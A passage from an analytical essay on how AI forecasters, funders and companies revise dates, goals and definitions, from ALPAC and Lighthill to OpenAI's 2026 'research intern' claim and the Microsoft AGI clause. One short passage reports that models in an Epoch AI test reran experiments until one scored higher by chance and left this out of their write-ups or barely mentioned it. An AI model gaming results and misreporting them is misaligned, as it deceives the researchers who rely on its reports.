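Any of these defences can be true. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% voted for sovereignty, so an expert who had predicted the breakup of Canada could reasonably say that it had almost happened. But the experts revealed their bias by using the defences unevenly, since those who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

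Musk used the timing defence in April 2019, when he conceded that he was sometimes late but said he got it done. The defence is strongest when the delay is short compared with the original forecast and the method works in the end. Simon's chess prediction fails the first condition because it came true thirty years late on a ten-year forecast. Tesla's promise of a coast-to-coast drive within fourteen months also fails it, even if we count Moss's supervised trip eight years later.

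How much a missed deadline matters also depends on what people wanted the forecast for. In 2019 Musk told buyers that a Tesla could earn its owner about $30,000 a year as a robotaxi. A car bought on that basis is now seven years old, so for its owner the timing was most of the promise. Waymo, a rival with different sensors and a different approach, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its service proved the general forecast that driverless taxis were coming, but it didn't help anyone who had bought a Tesla for the income.

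Musk also said in 2019 that regulators would not approve robotaxis everywhere at once. This was true, but it is a weak defence because Tesla did not have a finished system waiting for permission. Texas did not then require a permit, and by mid-2025 Tesla had not applied for one to test driverless cars in California.

The AI Futures Project has used some of the same defences. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, which is a claim about timing. He also moved his median back, so he did not use the defence to avoid revising his forecast. The reply that 2027 was only the most likely year resembles the defence that something unlikely happened, but it is sound because the later medians were already on record in April 2025. Lifland comes closer to the "right mistake" defence when he says on AXRP that the scenario moved many people in the right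 direction, toward thinking that AGI could come quickly. That might be a good reason to publish a scenario, but it isn't evidence that the date was accurate.

In August 2026, the team decided that all its forecasts from then on would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. It had previously been unclear about this, and some authors had been assuming the opposite of what its documentation implied. The change is sensible because it separates a question about technology from a question about politics. It also means that if governments or companies slow AI down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed. The team can fairly use this defence because it stated the assumption in advance, but only if there really is a slowdown.

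In early 2026, most of the forecasters would have bet against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027. If one does arrive that year, they will have a chance to say that they were almost wrong, which Tetlock's experts seldom did when their forecasts came true.

### What happened when the flood didn't come

A group that revises its date for a world-changing event is likely to remind people of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists and their hired observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. The group expected spacemen to rescue the believers before the flood. According to the book, when the prediction failed, the most committed members believed more firmly and began to seek converts and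 publicity, which they had previously avoided. The psychologists explained this as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central story is false and that the psychologists knew it. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before December 21. Afterwards Martin recanted, the recruiting stopped and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also influenced the group they were studying. Observers invented psychic messages, and Riecken, whom the members treated as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

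The archival evidence makes the book a much less reliable record of how people behave when left to themselves. How completely Martin gave up her beliefs is less clear, since she later spent decades passing on messages she attributed to higher beings, under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly's work doesn't settle whether cognitive dissonance exists, because psychologists have also studied it in many laboratory experiments.

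Even if the original account were accurate, it would describe one small group over a few weeks, when several of the people present were secretly working for the authors. It can't show whether an AI forecaster who moves a date is protecting a belief or responding to evidence. The AI Futures Project's record also fits the story poorly. The project moved its dates later during 2025, when progress looked slow, and earlier in three updates during 2026, with the largest change coming after METR reported an acceleration.

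## Replacing the goal when funders lose confidence

Tesla could keep postponing its dates because customers kept buying its cars. A grant-funded university laboratory has to persuade the same few officials every year or two, and they lose patience when it keeps telling them the machine needs another five years. The laboratory may then replace its broad goal with a narrower one that someone will fund or that the staff can finish.

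Replacing a goal is often sensible, because the broad aim may be impossible with the methods of the time. But it makes the original forecast hard to score, since the new goal has its own measure of success. Several large government programmes replaced their goals between the 1950s and the 1990s, sometimes openly and sometimes under a new name.

### Machine translation

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, predicted that machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important subject areas of several languages "five, perhaps three years hence." *Electronic Translation* (Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954) also records his caveat that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one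 end and take an English one out at the other. The demonstration used six rules, and Dostert thought that about a hundred might be enough for scientific literature in general.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the rules worked. The dictionary held 250 Russian stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents and some numerical codes. The stem "ugl-", for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". To translate it, the program checked the code on the ending that followed, and chose "angle" for one ending and "coal" for another. It could check only neighboring items, and the sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry, and a bigger dictionary could have handled more like them. The linguists had written codes specifically for the other twenty, which the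 journalists liked best.

Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract money, and eventually it did. In June 1956, after Soviet researchers had taken up the subject, Georgetown received a National Science Foundation grant with money that came from the CIA. Within a few months the researchers had abandoned the 1954 method. In January 1957, when the three years in Dostert's forecast were up, four groups at Georgetown were each trying a different approach.

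In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded most American research on machine translation, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a review committee, known as ALPAC. *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), the committee's report, put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC* (1996), Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer for American translation research, because the $20 million included computer equipment, other linguistics and $59,000 for the committee.

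The committee had good evidence that the results were poor. In one study, people read the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, and in machine output that an editor had corrected. Their scores, compared with those for the human translation, were:

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
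| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation wasn't cheap either. The Air Force's translation center in Ohio spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on corrected machine output, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that hired specialists part-time, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. It promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force's machine process took 109 days on average.

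These prices are not quite comparable. The $36 left out overhead and equipment costs, which made the machine look cheaper than it was. But an English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, partly because Russian has no articles. If 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the part-timers' price for those 1,000 Russian words would be about $21.

A better program alone would not have closed the gap. Editing made up 31% of the machine's $36 cost, and putting the final document together made up another 40%. Even a perfect program that needed no editor would have cut the cost only to about $25.

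The committee's most damaging finding was that there was no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The whole government spent about $13 million a year on translation, less than it had spent over ten years on research intended to make translation easier. Even if Dostert's forecast had come true on time, the committee would still have had reason to question the need for machine translation.

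Hutchins thinks the committee was right about quality but too narrow, since it considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignored commerce. The committee also unfairly compared later systems' attempts at ordinary scientific prose with the polished sentences of 1954. It quoted at length a translator who hated correcting machine output, although its own experiment had mixed results. Of 23 translators, eight found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and seven found it about the same or slightly easier.

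The committee proposed two new goals. One was to help human translators. The German armed forces had tested this by giving translators a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. The other was to advance computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which the committee wanted the government to fund as a science whether or not it improved translation.

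Other reviewers at the Academy feared that the report would end funding for computational linguistics too. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, therefore wrote a statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the field. This was more than the government had been spending annually on machine translation, on average, so Pierce was trying to change the goal without shrinking the budget.

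The main change after the report was that translation lost funding. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963 and Harvard's project had ended in 1964, while the University of Texas continued until 1975. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that only a few American institutions still had projects. In 1968 the researchers' professional association, the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, dropped "Machine Translation" from its name.

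ALPAC itself forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Four years later the Air Force began using Systran, a program by a former member of the Georgetown project. Its output was rough but good enough for analysts who wanted to know what a document was about.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, a single reviewer questioned AI research as a whole. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside AI, to survey the field. He completed the survey in 1972 after two months of reading and correspondence, and the council published it the next year with four replies. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagree about almost everything that mattered for funding.

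Lighthill thought that practical automation and computer models of the brain had each made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. He was much more critical of the general work on robots, language and problem-solving meant to connect them. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. If a game offers 30 moves at every turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves and about 656 billion sequences of eight. A program that manages a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in a warehouse. Programmers could reduce the search by adding rules of thumb, but Lighthill argued that the intelligence then came from the programmer.

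The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the purpose of basic AI research was to learn how to express and combine such rules. He also thought it irrelevant that progress had fallen short of "some of the wilder forecasts". This is a good defence of work already done, but the council was deciding what to fund next, so it had some reason to care how reliable the researchers' forecasts had been. In 1972, Lighthill had received letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

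Two of the other replies proposed giving up AI as a single goal. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities and thought it would be disastrous either to reject them all or to give them all privileged funding. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh argued that AI's main scientific value was in explaining human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science". The name lasted, and it gave researchers a goal that did not require building an intelligent machine by any date.

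Donald Michie, who also worked at Edinburgh, objected to Lighthill's categories. Lighthill had counted a robot that packed parcels as automation but had put computer chess with the robots. According to Michie, the category Lighthill condemned really included any experimental programming without an obvious application.

Michie had a particular reason to object. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, the most important AI center in Britain. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, describes the survey's purpose more neutrally, as helping the council decide on requests for support. Both accounts can be true, since Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. If Haigh is right, the council already wanted to withdraw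 the money, and the failed forecasts gave it a respectable argument for doing so.

British research continued on a smaller scale. The government returned to the field in the 1980s with its Alvey programme, which funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a narrower goal that avoided the name AI.

Lighthill's own forecasts had mixed results. He reported, with evident agreement, that most students of the subject did not expect broad, self-organizing systems with a large store of knowledge before 2000, and none appeared by then. But he described machine recognition of handwriting as "completely out of reach", and banks and post offices were using it by the late 1990s.

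### Military money in the United States

The American laboratories depended heavily on ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In the 1960s it gave MIT and Stanford large sums without competitive review or required deliverables. A laboratory funded this way had promised almost no specific goal, so it had little need to replace one.

Congress made this harder in November 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred military research money from any project without "a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973.) Its supporters worried about the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War. A year later Congress softened the wording to a "potential" relationship, as judged by the Secretary of Defense, but by then officials expected questions about the research they funded.

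The strongest pressure on the AI laboratories came in 1975, when George Heilmeier took over the agency, by then called DARPA, and asked what the military would get for its money. MIT worked on a program to transcribe hand-sent Morse code, and Stanford researchers worked on interpreting underwater sound to track submarines. The agency had already stopped paying for Shakey, the robot that *Life* had made famous, at SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute). SRI had moved on to an automated adviser for mechanics, which it tried out on an air compressor. It now built a system that answered questions in English about Navy ships.

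These projects changed what the laboratories promised more than what their researchers wanted to learn. Officers could now try the results and complain about them, but a program still had to interpret English to answer a Navy officer's question about a ship, and it still had to guess what the sender meant when transcribing bad Morse code.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh found that interest in AI grew quickly between 1974 and 1980, the years many histories call the first "AI winter". Those histories say that broken promises, and the Lighthill report in particular, caused money and interest to collapse. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. That is about 23% a year, compared with roughly 19% a year over the previous four years. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly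 a thousand people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

Membership is a poor measure of funding, because joining a society costs little and a student with an interest in AI counts as much as a professor who has just lost a grant. Haigh's figures therefore rule out a general collapse of the field, but they are compatible with severe cuts at a few laboratories. He suspects that any cuts fell mostly on the famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs, and that people therefore came to remember those laboratories' bad decade as the whole field's. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that a real winter began when the government-funded boom of the 1980s ended.

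Failed forecasts explain some of the cuts better than others. Machine translation is the clearest case, because the funders had the output tested and found it poor, though weak demand also counted against it. By contrast, Congress would probably have passed the Mansfield Amendment even if a computer had become chess champion in 1967, as Simon and Newell had predicted, because the dispute was about who should pay for university research. Heilmeier's demands fall in between. He wanted military results for military reasons, but researchers would have had more to show him if they had kept more of their promises.

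### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a computer that would reason with knowledge instead of mainly doing arithmetic. The goals, which the planners had presented in Tokyo the previous October, included a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, along with systems for speech, pictures and translation. The translation system was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and do 90% of the work, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation.

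The ministry eventually spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, on the project. It divided the work into stages of three, four and three years, with two natural points for changing direction. As the project went on, its central institute, ICOT, concentrated on parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and on logic programming languages for them. ICOT left translation and much of the work on speech and pictures to other Japanese programmes and companies.

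By 1992 the institute had machines with hundreds of processors that could exceed 100 million inferences per second, the low end of the original range, so it had met its most measurable target. But ordinary commercial computers had improved so much that few customers wanted a special machine for logic, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

In 1992 an American panel visited Japan, led by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher whose 1983 book had helped alarm Americans about the project. The panel credited ICOT with achievements in parallel computing but concluded that it had done little to advance AI. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the institute's director, told *The New York Times* that outsiders had exaggerated the project's aims. He was partly right. Foreign writers had made it sound like a plan to conquer the world's computer industry, but the translation target was in the planners'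 own documents.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA used the Japanese project to help persuade Congress to pay for an American one, the Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in October 1983. The case for the initiative therefore rested partly on an assumption about a rival. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), put the extra spending on computer research at about $1 billion over the decade to 1993.

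Roland and Shiman describe a disagreement at the start. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to develop chips, parallel computers and AI methods that many projects could share. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted military applications with dated milestones, because Congress would understand them. The published plan included both. It promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage a fleet in battle. These applications depended on the shared technology, which often did not arrive on time.

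The planners wanted the vehicle to eventually cross open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, it followed a kilometer of road at about 3 kilometers an hour. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers an hour on a road, but off the road it still moved at walking pace. DARPA stopped the demonstrations in 1988. The Navy had more success, and planners at its Pacific Fleet headquarters used one of the new expert systems to track ships' readiness.

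By then the agency had begun to change the goal. The mathematician Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready for such large projects. He cut funding for AI but continued to support parallel computers. In the early 1990s a federal programme in high-performance computing replaced the initiative. Its best-known goal was a computer that performed a trillion operations per second. Anyone could check that by timing the computer on a suitable test problem, whereas there had never been an agreed test for "machine intelligence".

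Roland and Shiman judge that the initiative produced several useful technologies but did not achieve machine intelligence. The goal changed for several reasons. The vehicle's poor performance supported Schwartz's doubts, Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and by the end of the decade the Japanese project looked much less threatening. A new director with different scientific tastes might have cut the AI work even if the vehicle had kept to its schedule.

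### What the funders could do

All these funders could act when they lost confidence. Most of their money came with fixed terms. Between 1954 and 1964, for example, the National Science Foundation gave MIT a series of separate grants for machine translation, starting with $18,700, and each new grant required a new decision. The funders could also appoint reviewers with access to people and figures that outsiders lacked. ALPAC obtained the Air Force's costs and commissioned its own tests of translation quality. If the reviewers' findings were bad, the funders could decline to renew the funding without having to prove that anyone had broken a promise.

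The public, which paid for the research, had none of these powers. Someone who read about the 1954 demonstration in the newspaper could not ask for the dictionary or try a new sentence, and would not have known that the CIA was behind the grant that followed. The funders also did not always use their powers on the public's behalf. ALPAC considered the needs of government agencies, but a Canadian publisher who had to produce every manual in two languages might have reached a different conclusion. The Science Research Council published Lighthill's survey only after all his specific comments on British research had been removed, so British taxpayers could read his opinion of AI in general but not of the laboratories they were paying for.

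## Meeting a deadline by defining the target

An organization can also keep a goal's name and deadline but decide late what the goal means. Any dispute over such a redefinition is about what counts as success. How suspicious outsiders should be depends a good deal on when the definition was written. ARPA's speech programme had a numerical definition five years before its deadline. OpenAI published its definition of an "automated research intern" in the same announcement in which it said it had built one. Microsoft and OpenAI put artificial general intelligence into a contract, renegotiated how they would recognize it, and eventually took it out.

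### Speech understanding, 1971 to 1976

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the committee on machine translation, questioned in his letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" whether most work on speech recognition was science. ARPA funded a speech programme anyway, at about $3 million a year, but with an unusually exact target. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell proposed performance goals, which Reddy contrasts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* with the "vague objectives" the group might have set.

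In 1977 Dennis Klatt of MIT compared the results with the specification in his "Review of the ARPA Speech Understanding Project". Harpy, a program from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, had met it:

| Requirement | Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Five |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 practice sentences |
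| Grammar | Artificial | Artificial |
| Subject | Narrow | Finding documents |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

An error of meaning is one that makes the program misunderstand the request, so Harpy could mishear a "the" without penalty. For speed, the study group wanted a system that would take a few times as long as the speaker did, on a computer that performed 100 million instructions per second. Such a machine takes three seconds to perform 300 million instructions. Harpy used less than a tenth of the computing allowed, but Carnegie Mellon's computer performed only about 0.4 million instructions per second, so Harpy needed over a minute to process each second of speech.

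Harpy was not the only contender. ARPA had also given contracts to two companies, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC), and KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* records a demonstration of four systems in September 1976. Klatt's figures for them were:

| System | Sentences understood | Possible next words, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 95% | 33 |
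| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 91% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II, with a looser grammar | 74% | 46 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 44% | 195 |
| SDC's system | 24% | 105 |

The right-hand column explains much of the difference. Harpy's designers had compiled in advance every sentence its grammar allowed into one large network of speech sounds. The program matched the incoming sound against paths through the network and dropped the paths that fitted badly. At each word it therefore had to choose among only about 33 candidates instead of all 1,011. HWIM, which answered questions about a travel budget, had to choose among about 195, so it faced roughly 250,000 times as many possible seven-word sentences as Harpy. HWIM's 44% might have been the more impressive engineering, but the specification didn't account for the difficulty of the grammar.

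The researchers thought they had done what ARPA asked, and they wanted a follow-on programme, but ARPA declined to fund one. Daniel Crevier, in his history *AI* (1993), writes that the agency believed it had been promised a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot, and felt duped when it got one that understood only sentences built in a prescribed way. Crevier dates the cancellation of a $3 million-a-year contract to 1974, before the September 1976 demonstration, so the details of his account may be unreliable.

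The researchers were right about the wording of the specification, which allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow subject and did not mention pilots. But the study group had set no minimum for the number of possible next words, so a laboratory could make its own test easier by writing a more restrictive grammar. A 5% error rate would not have mattered to an officer who had to memorize the permitted sentences and then wait a minute for an answer.

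The people at ARPA had also changed. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office when the study group reported, left in 1973, and by 1976 George Heilmeier was asking all the AI laboratories for military results. A later official can accept that a programme met its specification and still think his predecessor chose the wrong specification. The agency returned to speech in the 1980s, and Harpy's method of keeping only the most promising paths became a standard part of speech recognition. Both suggest that the follow-on would have been worth funding.

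### OpenAI's research intern

On October 28, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said in a livestream that OpenAI's targets were an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern* reports that Altman expected such systems to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and warned "we may totally fail at this goal". He called the dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

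Nobody defined "intern" in much detail. The Information reported the next day that OpenAI expected systems able to do AI research "on the level of a research intern". A summary of the livestream, *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, describes a system that would significantly speed up researchers' work by using a lot of computing power.

About six months before the deadline, an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had met its goal. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* gives an edited version of his answer. He distinguished an intern from a fully automated researcher by how long the system could work alone and how specific its instructions had to be. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or a request to run an evaluation differently. He didn't expect a system to be able to respond usefully to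 "go solve alignment" that year. He didn't give a number of hours or a success rate.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that, "according to our measurements", the company had reached its goal of building a research intern. The paper defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

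This definition fits what Pachocki had said in the spring, so OpenAI did not invent it from scratch in September. It also fairly describes many human interns, who need direction too. But it drops the hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and the word "can" sets no minimum success rate. A system that finishes one three-day task in ten "can" carry out three-day tasks, as can one that finishes nine in ten. Nobody can show that OpenAI weakened its definition, because it had not published an earlier one.

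### The September evidence

Most of the figures OpenAI gave in September were about how much its staff used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day that people in the research organization worked, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power.

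OpenAI's figure of 3.1 counts "effort", so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full day to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, overstates the figure by taking it to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

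OpenAI also looked at whether the agents succeeded, which is more relevant to its definition. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged the outcome, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once. These were the longest tasks that OpenAI discussed in the body of the announcement, and they take a skilled researcher at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days.

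Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for setting, defining, measuring and grading its own goal. An outsider who doubts the result has nothing to check it against. The grade could still be right, since OpenAI knows far more about its agents than anyone else does, and it volunteered the figure about human intervention even though the figure weakened its case.

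### What later tests measured

Ten weeks later OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) with better evidence. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes it, agents completed the following shares of tasks without any human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
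| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures measure success on real work that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, which is a much better measure than spending. They also suggest that the agents were far from doing long tasks alone. If a three-day job consists of three day-long tasks, and an agent has an independent 35% chance of finishing each one, it would finish the whole job unaided about 4% of the time. This is consistent with the September definition, which allows human direction, but a manager who heard "intern" might have hoped for an agent that could do more on its own.

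OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing what they delegate. That effect could be large because success varied so much by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see a 52% success rate. If it learned from experience and made three-quarters of its requests about monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66% with the same agents.

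The researchers had mixed opinions of the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If the original aim was to speed up researchers, the survey is some of the best evidence that OpenAI achieved it, although the trade was hypothetical.

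*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more ambitious test by Epoch AI, which gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

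Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored higher by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's omitted it.

Epoch's test required the model to do the whole research process, including coming up with the idea, whereas an intern under OpenAI's definition gets the idea from a person. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence about the March 2028 target than about the September 2026 one. The test also covered only one problem, and OpenAI had newer models by the time the results appeared. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but its training data probably included the human paper, so Epoch could not count its method as a discovery. The misleading write-ups are relevant to the intern claim, because someone who delegates three days of work and then has to check every result saves much less than three days.

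AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes narrow tasks that a computer can check from research without a clear measure of success. OpenAI's agents may meet the company's definition of a competent intern and still be poor researchers by Epoch's definition.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights would run until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than until a set date, so somebody would eventually have to decide whether OpenAI had reached it.

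*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the same weakness as Herbert Simon's "any work that a man can do". A court would have to decide what "most" means, and whether a system outperforms an accountant if it works faster but occasionally fabricates receipts.

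The two companies apparently wanted a firmer definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, because a very popular program that filled in tax forms might qualify while a brilliant machine given away free might not. It makes more sense as a term in an investment contract, since it ties the end of Microsoft's rights to the point at which the investors could expect their full return. It was also harder to measure than it looks, because an accountant can add up profits that a company has made, but the reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate them, which is a forecast.

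In October 2025, on the day OpenAI announced its new corporate form, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel verified one. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 in either case. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to gain from its own declaration, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members or give a test for them to apply.

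The companies reaffirmed the definition and the procedure on February 27, 2026, then announced another agreement on April 27. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it was gone.

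There is little reason to blame a failed forecast, since neither company had promised AGI by a date. The reasons they gave were simplicity and predictability, and OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to sign because it gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. Still, the clause had depended on the assumption that the parties would be able to recognize AGI when it arrived. They replaced that assumption with a profit figure, then with a panel, and finally with calendar dates.

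OpenAI and Microsoft both agreed to these changes, so neither could complain that the other had changed the target. The public had no part in negotiating the removal of the AGI exclusion, even though OpenAI had presented it as a way to keep the most powerful technology available for everyone's benefit.

### Who wrote the definition and who judged the result

| Target | Who wrote the definition | Who measured | Who judged |
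|---|---|---|---|
| Speech understanding | A study group, five years ahead | The contractors | ARPA, when it decided on further funding |
| Research intern | OpenAI, publicly only when it declared success | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AGI, under the October 2025 terms | OpenAI and Microsoft | Nobody before the clause ended | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |

ARPA's arrangement was not fully independent, because future contractors helped set the targets they would be judged against. Newell and Reddy were both at Carnegie Mellon, and the study group also included people from BBN and SDC. However, they set the targets before they knew the results, and someone else controlled the money afterwards.

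OpenAI has a reasonable defence for not doing the same. In October 2025 it could not have known in much detail how its researchers would use agents a year later, and a premature definition can reward the wrong thing. Harpy's designers, for example, met every numerical target with a grammar that few people would have wanted to use. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

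This is a good argument for changing a definition as people learn more, but a much weaker one for publishing the first definition along with the verdict. By the spring of 2026 Pachocki had the two dimensions he needed, and he could have put provisional numbers on them while the result was still uncertain. He could also have drawn on Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current systems automate each one. OpenAI used the paper's categories to sort the work that agents did, but not to specify how much of that work an intern had to be able to do.

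If an organization refines a definition as it learns more, the definition should sometimes become harder to meet, just as an honest forecaster's dates should sometimes move closer. OpenAI has published only one definition of an intern, so nobody can yet check whether its definitions ever become harder to meet.

OpenAI's automated researcher, due by March 2028, will provide another case. In October 2025 the company called it a "true automated AI researcher", and in September 2026 it described a system that can "work under human supervision". OpenAI has not said whether the supervision is a safety measure for a capable system or whether the system will still need help.

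## Rewriting the mission

A mission usually has no deadline, so nobody can say it failed on a particular date. But an organization also forecasts how it will carry out its mission, including what the work will cost and which research will succeed. When one of those forecasts fails, the organization can change its methods, its legal form or the mission itself.

### What a mission statement binds

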